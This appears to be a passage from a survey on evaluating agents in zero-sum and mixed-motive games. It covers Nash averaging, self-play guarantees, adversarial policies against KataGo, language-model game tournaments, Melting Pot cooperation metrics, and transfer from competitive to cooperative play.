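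A different problem is that adding copies of one agent can change the ratings of the others. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. If someone enters a second copy of C, B gains an opponent it usually beats and A gains one it usually loses to. B then rises to the top and A falls to the bottom, even though no agent plays any differently. A developer could therefore raise a program's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

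### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' answer, Nash averaging, lets an equilibrium decide how much each opponent should count. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of agents, convert the win probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 99% chance becomes 4.6, a 50% chance 0 and a 1% chance −4.6.
2. Use the resulting table as the payoff matrix of a new game in which each of two players picks an agent. Swapping the agents reverses the sign, so this game is symmetric and zero-sum, and its value is 0.
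3. Find the equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3. Adding a copy of C changes the weights to 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 each for C and its copy, but every agent's rating stays at 0. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the others' ratings depend only on how they perform against it.

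The method's ratings can change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents form a cycle, and the researchers gradually give the first an overall advantage. All three ratings stay at 0 until the advantage reaches a certain size, when the second agent's rating drops to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning. Near that point, a tiny error in the measured win rates can change the rating a great deal. The method also rates agents only against others in the pool, whereas exploitability covers every possible opponent.

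Researchers still use equilibrium mixtures as opponents. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computed an equilibrium over ten trained policies and measured other policies' win rates against that mixture. *α-Rank* (2019) ranks strategies by how long an evolving population would spend on each, and it also ranks rock, paper and scissors equally.

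*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where users submit prompts and compare two models' answers, and these comparisons determine the models' Elo ratings. Many similar prompts distort these ratings much as copies of an agent do. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, successive models specialized in the skill that happened to be most common among the prompts, and adding the prompts that best separated the models made this worse. With equilibrium ratings, the models kept improving across different skills.

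Liu and colleagues' rating game has three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model. The king and the rebel want opposite results, while the prompt player earns more when one answer is clearly better. Because the payoffs no longer add to zero, the equilibria that Nash averaging relies on become hard to compute in the worst case. They are also no longer interchangeable, so someone has to choose one. Liu and colleagues designed a selection rule that picks a single equilibrium and isn't affected by duplicate entries. They tested it on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and cautioned that the judge might prefer its own answers.

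### What self-play guarantees

Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games because their equilibria are interchangeable. An agent that finds an equilibrium strategy by playing itself can use it safely against unfamiliar opponents, even if they have learned a different one.

No-regret learning rules are also certain to get there. Suppose two players finish a long series of rounds with average regrets of at most ε, meaning that no single fixed strategy would have earned either of them more than ε extra per round. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the mixed strategies they used, and u the row player's average payoff. Then:

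maxₓ xᵀAȳ ≤ u + ε

min_y x̄ᵀAy ≥ u − ε

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

maxₓ xᵀAȳ − min_y x̄ᵀAy ≤ 2ε.

The left side is the exploitability of x̄ plus that of ȳ. As regret shrinks towards zero, so does the exploitability of these average strategies. The proof works only for zero-sum games because it uses the same matrix A for both players' regrets.

The guarantee covers the players' average strategies, but their latest strategies can be very exploitable. For example, an agent might start with rock and retrain each generation to beat its previous version, so it plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rates would suggest constant progress, but every version has the maximum exploitability of 10. An even mixture of the last three versions has an exploitability of zero.

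Gradient learners, which change their strategies in small steps, can circle too. In matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1 and a step size of η, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.05, the players' distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 35 steps, until one player always chooses the same side. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge. Its own methods train approximate best responses, then adjust the strategies to reduce what those responses gain.

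People show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013), players chose each item close to a third of the time overall, but their choices cycled around the equilibrium about once every 35 rounds, and the cycles did not fade over 300 rounds.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, which was trained by self-play, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against frozen copies of it. The opponents could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights.

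The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness in their own copy of AlphaZero, though that copy would have won those games under ordinary human scoring. Because one could dismiss such wins as a technicality, Wang and colleagues blocked early passing and trained a new opponent.

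The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough for KataGo to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and sometimes fell only one move before the capture. Yet this opponent loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle.

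These results allow a rough calculation of KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players swap colours so that the game's value is zero, the trained opponent's 97.3% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. KataGo's record against professionals and other programs did not reveal this, because none of them had played in the way that exposed it. If a rating pool contained only KataGo, the trained opponent and an amateur, Nash averaging would rate all three equal, as it does any three-way cycle. Equal ratings make sense as a worst-case judgement but do not help someone choose a Go teacher.

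Other Go programs shared the weakness, and humans could exploit it too. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have used the strategy against several other strong programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original opponent then won none of its 50 games against a version that used 32 search steps. After further training, the opponent used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of games against the repaired program running 4,096 search steps.

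Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New opponents beat all of them often:

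| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

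The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps. Training against a known attack also took less computing than finding a new one, with attackers using 18 times as much as defenders in the nine-round experiment. But most of the reliable attacks were variants of the same ring trick, which human players easily learn to avoid. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would reveal its mistakes. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but tested neither.

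### Contests between language models

Contests between language models have become more common since Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, but according to Chessdom, the organizers based the ranking on more than 40 games between each pair of models. The platform added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden teams and persuasion, in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

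*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that keeps such rankings up to date across ten games. It schedules more matches between models whose order is still uncertain, which saved about 62% of the episodes. It also balances the games so that those with the most matches do not dominate. The ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same kind of prediction as Elo, so they cannot represent cycles either.

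Large card-game contests now include very recent models. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, wrote a program that generates new two-player zero-sum betting games, so that models cannot have memorized the solutions. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches of 50 such games. Each match was a single deal, and models played every deal from both seats to cancel out lucky cards. The researchers rated models by their average margin in chips:

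| Model | Rating (chips per game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 |

The order among the top models is uncertain, but cycles do not seem to be a serious problem. In 41 of the 47 pairs that met, the higher-rated model did better, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. The choice of score matters more, since the order changed somewhat when the researchers counted wins instead of chips.

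Exact equilibria could be calculated for 27 of the games. Against equilibrium play, five leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. This shows that the leading models rarely make moves that lose chips to an equilibrium player, but it doesn't show that they are hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses each move equally often, but loses every round to one who always chooses paper.

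The models are somewhat exploitable because they rarely randomize as equilibrium play requires. The strongest almost always gives the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent who knew this could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest. However, the estimate assumes that the model follows equilibrium play in its other decisions, so an opponent who exploits several predictable decisions at once might gain more. Models in the tournament could not detect these patterns because they had no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponent's identity.

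A separate experiment measured how well models exploit opponents by having them play against simple programs with fixed strategies. The researchers scored each model from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best). The three leading models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 when they knew the program's strategy, which is perfect within sampling error. Without that knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 with or without it.

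Results in other games are less favourable. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The 13 models are probably older than the newest ones in GENSTRAT.

*Not Yet* (2026) reports tournaments in which humans outperformed language models at a two-player game of dividing resources among nine states. Each state has one vote, which goes to the player who allocates more to it and is split if they tie. Each entrant submitted one fixed allocation to face the others. Any fixed allocation is easy to exploit, because an opponent who knows it can usually give up the state where it is strongest and narrowly win the rest. Success therefore depended on guessing what the other entrants would submit.

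Zero-sum games are also starting to be used to train language models. *GameSmith* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes new two-player games and a smaller model learns from them. The smaller model first imitated a larger model's self-play, which raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Its own self-play then raised the score to 64.9, so most of the gain came from imitation.

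## Why do measures of cooperation fail in zero-sum environments?

Measures of cooperation are usually based on the players' rewards. Researchers add up the whole group's reward, or check how one agent's behaviour affects the rewards of the others. In a zero-sum environment the total reward never changes, so the first measure gives the same number for all behaviour. The second only shows who won, because every gain is another player's loss.

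### What each measure becomes

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents to collect apples on a shared map, where apples grow back faster if more of them are left nearby. The researchers summarized the group's behaviour with four numbers:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all the agents, divided by the length of the episode.
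- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is later if the apples last.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play. The others are sitting out a time-out because another agent hit them with a beam.

With N agents and returns R₁, R₂ and so on, the formula for equality is:

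equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Leibo and colleagues, who introduced Melting Pot in 2021, used a version that counts negative returns as zero. The table shows the results of both versions for single rounds of two games.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Equality | Equality, negative returns as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors: a win | 10, −10 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |
| Rock, paper, scissors: a draw | 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
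| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two measures complement each other. The total separates mutual cooperation from mutual defection, and equality picks out the outcome in which one player exploits the other. In rock, paper, scissors the total is always zero, and the first formula for equality breaks down because it divides by the total. The second formula gives 0.5 whenever somebody wins, whether by one point or a thousand. (The 2021 paper describes equality as 0 when only one player has a positive return, but its formula gives 1 divided by the number of players.)

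Adding a constant to everyone's payoffs makes equality computable again, but its value then depends on the constant. If the winner of matching pennies gets 1 and the loser 0, equality is 0.5. If both get 9 points more, equality rises to 0.97, although neither player's preferences have changed.

Measuring how much an agent benefits others fails for a different reason. With two players, the other player's return is the tested agent's return with the sign reversed, so ranking agents by their benefit to others reverses their ranking by skill. An agent that loses every encounter looks the most generous. Leibo and colleagues left zero-sum environments out of their measurements of impact on others because the impact there is "negative by definition". Strictly, it is negative only if the tested agents gain overall.

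In a zero-sum game with n players, if the tested agent's return is r, the other players' average return is −r/(n − 1). This average does not show any alliance, because it combines an ally's gain with an outsider's loss.

Sustainability and peace can still be calculated in a zero-sum environment because they don't depend on the total reward, but Perolat and colleagues' results show why they are hard to interpret alone. Early in training, the agents acted randomly and found plenty of apples. They then learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as they had by acting randomly. Later the total recovered while peace declined. The agents had learned to hit each other with the beam, and since each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, fewer of them were harvesting at any time and the apples could grow back. Judging by peace alone,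 one would have concluded that the group was doing worse. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number is adequate when agents have mixed incentives. In a zero-sum environment, peace can also rise or fall, but the total stays constant, so comparing the two doesn't help interpret the change.

Another approach is to count helpful actions. *SocialJax*, which rebuilds several Melting Pot environments to run faster, uses a different count for each environment, such as the number of polluted river tiles that agents clean or the number of apples they leave on the map. These counts can mislead too. Agents trained to be altruistic sometimes left apples unpicked so that others could have them, which raised the count but lowered the group's return. The researchers could tell that this was wasteful because the return fell. In a two-player zero-sum game, helpful actions give points to the opponent,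 and the group's return is always zero, so it can't show whether giving the points away did any good.

### Training agents to value others' rewards

The same cancellation affects training. A prosocial agent learns from the group's average reward instead of its own. In a zero-sum environment, that average is zero at every step, whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Leibo and colleagues trained prosocial versions of all their algorithms for the other environments but none for the zero-sum ones.

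Sharing only part of the reward doesn't help. In one method that *SocialJax* tests, each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other agents. If the rewards add to zero, an agent that earns r ends up with:

sr − r(1 − s)/(n − 1) = r(ns − 1)/(n − 1)

This is a positive multiple of r for any s above 1/n, so the agent remains as selfish as before. It is zero at s = 1/n, where everyone shares equally. The table compares this result with the returns that *SocialJax* reports for two social dilemmas. The top row shows the weight an agent gives another agent's reward relative to its own.

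| Weight on another agent's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Return in Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Training reward for winning one point, two-player zero-sum game | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |

In Clean Up, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns nothing. Selfish agents let the river get too dirty and ended up with no apples to collect. Agents that shared all their rewards did much better, though not as well as those that shared only part of them. When everyone gets the same reward, it is hard for an agent to learn which of its actions earned it, and some agents can benefit from the others' work without contributing.

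*SocialJax* also tests a method that gives each agent a target for the balance between its own reward and the others'. The balance is measured as an angle, arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and the agent is penalized for missing its target. In Clean Up, agents had a return of 0.02 with the most selfish target and 1,410.53 with the most altruistic one. With two players and zero-sum rewards, the angle is −45° whenever either player scores. The penalty is then the same for winning and losing, so it can't make an agent more cooperative toward its opponent.

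### Focal and background populations

Melting Pot includes both zero-sum and mixed-motive environments, so its designers needed one score that would work for all of them. They separate the physical environment, called the substrate, from the agents in it. Researchers train a population of agents on the substrate for as long as they like, then place some of them, called focal agents, among background bots that they did not encounter in training. A substrate with a particular set of bots is a test scenario, and Agapiou and colleagues provide more than 250 of them.

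In a resident scenario, the focal agents are the majority, so the test is usually whether they keep cooperating with one another when unfamiliar bots join. In a visitor scenario, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the bots' behavior. Leibo and colleagues compare this to building self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be a few among many or most of the traffic. The 2021 version also had a "universalization" test, which filled every player slot with copies of one policy to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

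The score is the average return of the focal agents alone. Agapiou and colleagues explain that they could not always use the total return over all players, since it is zero in every zero-sum substrate. Leaving out the bots avoids this problem. If m focal agents have an average return of F and n bots have an average return of B, then mF + nB = 0, but F can be any size.

Points won between focal agents still cancel out in the focal average. In several of the 2021 scenarios for the eight-player version of Running With Scissors, four focal agents meet four bots. Suppose the focal agents win 60 points from the bots, and one of them also wins 20 points from another focal agent. The focal average is 60/4 = 15 with or without those 20 points, so it measures only what the focal agents take from the bots. If all eight players are focal, as in training or a universalization test, the average is always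 zero, however well they play.

The focal agents nevertheless have a reason to avoid each other. Under the 2021 rules, the loser of an encounter was out of the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps, time it could have spent winning points from bots. In the scenario where every bot always plays rock, Leibo and colleagues describe the task as collecting paper, avoiding the other focal agents and going after the bots. Avoiding each other is a form of cooperation against the bots, and it raises the focal score if it works, but so does being good at rock, paper, scissors. The later version puts one focal agent among seven bots, so it has no other focal agent to cooperate with.

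### How prosocial agents did in mixed-motive tests

The Melting Pot papers compared selfish and prosocial versions of standard learning algorithms in 2021 and again, with improved algorithms and more scenarios, in 2022. The prosocial agents did worse overall both times. In Clean Up, however, they were the only ones that did clearly better than random play in either year, because the selfish agents had the skills to clean the river but no reason to do it.

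In Leibo and colleagues' 2021 Stag Hunt experiment, two of the three prosocial versions did about as well as the selfish ones when playing with their training partners. With unfamiliar bots, they scored closer to random play. The researchers explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. "Exploit" is a strong word here, since a hare hunter gains nothing from the other player's cooperation.

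In the 2022 results, by contrast, prosocial agents performed best in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two of the apple-harvesting environments. Their earlier weakness was therefore not inherent to prosocial training. The comparison doesn't show what made the difference, because the researchers had changed the algorithms, the computing setup and many of the scenarios.

Coins needs more care because its standard scores are misleading. Two players collect coins in two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players pick up every coin they can, half the coins are the wrong colour, so each coin adds 1 point to the total and subtracts 1 on average. Agents that ignore colour therefore average about zero, while agents that collect only their own colour get a large positive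 return. A total of zero in Coins means that the players have failed to cooperate, whereas in a zero-sum environment the total is zero however the players behave.

Agapiou and colleagues scaled scores from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In Coins, a random agent's return was so negative that all the trained agents looked good by comparison. But when the researchers watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate, including the prosocial ones. Agents in *SocialJax* later learned to cooperate. With a fully shared reward, they collected about 164 coins in their own colour, compared with about 101 for selfish agents. But they played with partners from their own training, which is an easier test than playing with unfamiliar ones.

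The measures of impact on others were informative in these environments. In 2021, bots usually had higher returns alongside prosocial agents. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but also made returns slightly less equal across bots, probably because there weren't enough prosocial partners for every bot to exploit.

### One refusal, several verdicts

Selfish learners end up refusing to help in both the donation game and its zero-sum version, even though refusing is a failure in the donation game and correct play in the zero-sum version.

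Even within a social dilemma, the verdict on a refusal depends on the partner. Melting Pot's scenarios for Coins include these bots:

- One always picks up every coin. A focal agent gets its highest score by doing the same.
- One starts out taking only its own colour but retaliates for 100 steps if the focal agent takes a single wrong coin. The focal agent does best by sticking to its own colour.
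- One takes only its own colour whatever happens. The focal agent does best by taking everything.

In the last case, the focal agent gains 1 for each wrong coin and the bot loses 2, so the behaviour with the highest focal score lowers the total. An evaluator who cares about the agent's own success and one who cares about the pair would give opposite verdicts on this behaviour. They couldn't disagree in this way in a two-player zero-sum game, because the total is always zero and the second evaluator would have no basis for preferring one behaviour to another.

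In one Clean Up scenario, everyone is better off if the focal agents don't help clean the river. Three focal agents join four bots that spend most of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The river needs no more cleaning, so the focal agents should eat the apples instead. A focal agent that goes to clean would score well on a count of cleaned tiles but badly on other measures.

### The Melting Pot contest

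The focal average makes zero-sum environments measurable, but it has a drawback that became clear in a public contest in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted over 600 participants. The organizers wanted to measure "cooperative intelligence", so they used only scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goals while also raising social welfare, which they defined as the sum of all players' rewards. That rule excludes zero-sum environments, because nothing can raise a sum that is always zero. The organizers chose the Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, a berry-growing environment called Allelopathic Harvest, and Territory: Rooms, in which players earn rewards by claiming pieces of wall.

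Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 unseen scenarios, and eight beat the best earlier Melting Pot result. But teams with high focal scores often left the bots with low returns. In one recorded episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents cooperated against the only outsider, eliminating it before dividing the territory between themselves.

The top-ranked entry was a set of hand-written rules, with no learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began by turning and firing a beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider and attacked it if they could reach it. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall and assigned jobs according to who stood closest to the water. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they went for "defect" items whenever they could see any.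 Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight entries separately and found that this one, despite winning overall, was the worst of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The focal average leaves out whatever the bots lose. In a zero-sum environment, the bots' returns have to be left out, because including them would make every score zero. In the contest's environments, though, including them would have shown how much damage the winners did. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare and ranked the teams separately for each environment. They also noted that entries with hand-written rules exploited the scoring more than entries that learned.

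### Scores that depend on the partners

Mixed-motive tests can detect cooperation, but they lack the fixed standard that zero-sum games have. An agent's score depends on which partners the designers choose, and no choice is neutral. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma with each of three partners. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one is "grim", which cooperates until the agent defects and then defects for good.

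| Agent's policy | Cooperative partner | Grim partner | Defecting partner | Average | Average with a second grim partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 | 22.0 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23.0 | 24.8 |

Always defecting ranks first when there is one partner of each kind, but adding a second grim partner moves it to last. All three kinds of partner resemble bots in Melting Pot's scenarios, so a designer who adds a few more of one kind can change which algorithm looks best.

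Scores in zero-sum games also depend on the opponents, but in those games an evaluator can use exploitability instead, which judges a policy by its worst case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst-case standard rates always defecting as optimal, even though that policy never cooperates. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round, and no policy can guarantee more, because no policy can earn more than 1 against a partner that always defects.

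The organizers of a later contest tried to avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which behaviour counts as cooperative. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five environments in which language models negotiate, haggle and organize collective action in ordinary English. The researchers designed the partners so that an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. The score is the share of agents in the group that play cooperative strategies, so nobody has to add different players' points together or decide whether they are worth the same. The agents had moderate success in negotiation but did poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

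This approach makes the standard explicit, but it still depends on the designers' judgement because they choose the partners and the list of cooperative strategies. They also could not extend it to a two-player zero-sum game, because such a game has no mutual gains.

Recent results confirm that good scores with one set of partners may not carry over to others. *Molten Pot*, a 2026 benchmark built on five Melting Pot substrates, tests agents that learn only from recordings of earlier play. It has 47 scenarios and about a terabyte of recordings. In the simplest tests, the partners stay the same. In others, an agent faces many kinds of partner without being told which it has met, or kinds that are missing from its training data. All four algorithms tested showed clear limitations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), which announced Claude Formanek's seminar on the benchmark,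 calls the problem a "social robustness gap". Existing algorithms may earn high returns, but they often fail when the social situation changes, for example when agents switch roles or when partners tolerate fewer defections before they retaliate.

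## Do results from zero-sum play carry over to settings where agents can cooperate?

Three different things could carry over from zero-sum games to games in which agents can cooperate:

- general skill, such as planning ahead or predicting another player's moves,
- a disposition to compete, which would lead an agent to turn down gains it could share,
- a ranking, so that the agents that do best in competition also do best elsewhere.

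An agent that learns to plan ahead by playing chess might use that skill to help a partner or to exploit one. Evidence that its planning skill carries over to settings where agents can cooperate is therefore not evidence that it will cooperate.

### When the other player makes a mistake

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an optimal strategy averages at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one that makes mistakes. But when two players share a payoff, one player's mistake can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with an AI agent and a human who each go left or right. The matrices below adapt this example, starting with the zero-sum game.

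| | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1, −1 | 8, −8 |
| Agent goes right | 3, −3 | 7, −7 |

The human does better by going left whatever the agent does, so the agent goes right and expects 3. If the human goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

Now suppose both players receive the agent's payoff.

| | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1, 1 | 8, 8 |
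| Agent goes right | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

The human now does better by going right, so the agent goes left and expects 8. If the human goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the table.

The agent's best choice in the second game depends on how often the human makes mistakes. If the human mistakenly goes left with probability e, the agent earns an average of 8 − 7e by going left and 7 − 4e by going right. Going left is better only if e is below 1/3. In the zero-sum game, an agent that knows nothing about its opponent can still guarantee itself at least 3 by going right.

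Two agents that make no mistakes can still fail to cooperate if they have learned different conventions. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 for meeting at either of two stations and 0 for missing each other. An agent trained by self-play will learn to meet its own copy every time. But if separate training runs settle on each station half the time, agents from different runs will meet half the time. With ten equally likely stations, they would meet one time in ten. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem at equilibrium, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

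Carroll and colleagues mention a case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Agents that trained together learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code that no human partner would immediately understand.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks who share a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

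The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games for each. They split the recordings in half and trained one model on each half to imitate the players. One model served as the training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other took the place of a human in the tests.

Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled to score as well as a plain imitation model. The agent trained with an imitation model did much better with the stand-in. The stand-in's clumsiness explains only part of the self-play agents' poor results, since an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored far higher with it.

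Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference between agent types was statistically significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01) but smaller than in the simulations, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits and the simulated partner could not.

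Some of those habits were rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only one and waited beside it for a soup while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into people who went the other way.

These agents learned in Overcooked itself, so the experiment shows a weakness of self-play as a training method for cooperation, but not how an agent trained on a zero-sum game would play Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each kitchen layout, and suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many layouts.

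Later researchers made the training more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent trains with many self-play partners from different runs and different stages of training, so it meets both skilled and unskilled cooks. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where this variety is not enough. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice, so all the training partners make it. When a human partner prefers to make tomato soup, the agent disrupts that plan.

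Other work varies the kitchens used in training. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 layouts for training and tested agents alongside a model of a human player in five layouts they had not seen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and kitchens, and reports better results than earlier methods in the five original kitchens. Its tests included 73 people, who played 200-step games in two of those kitchens. The training partners in this method still come from self-play, which suggests the problem in 2019 was the narrow range of partners and kitchens more than self-play itself.

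### Does general skill transfer?

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7. Models that had already had more training gained less, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained 2 points.

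The small model also got better at games it had never played. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 8% to 32% in Snake and from 0.2% to 99.8% in a dice game. Much of this gain may come from learning to follow a game's instructions, because an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 25% of the Snake games and 98% of the dice games.

Liu and colleagues did not test cooperation, and they list cooperative games as future work. Even Simple Negotiation, where a trade can make both players richer because they value resources differently, is zero-sum. The final reward is only +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw, so such a trade does not affect either player's reward unless it changes who wins.

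*Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play mainly teaches tricks for one game, because the reward depends only on the result. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general enough to use elsewhere.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested cooperation more directly in *MARSHAL*. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-4B on different games, then had each copy play two small versions of Hanabi with itself. The scores below are average points per game.

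| Training games | Mini Hanabi (maximum 4) | Simple Hanabi (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Mini Hanabi | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| All three | 2.17 | 2.21 |

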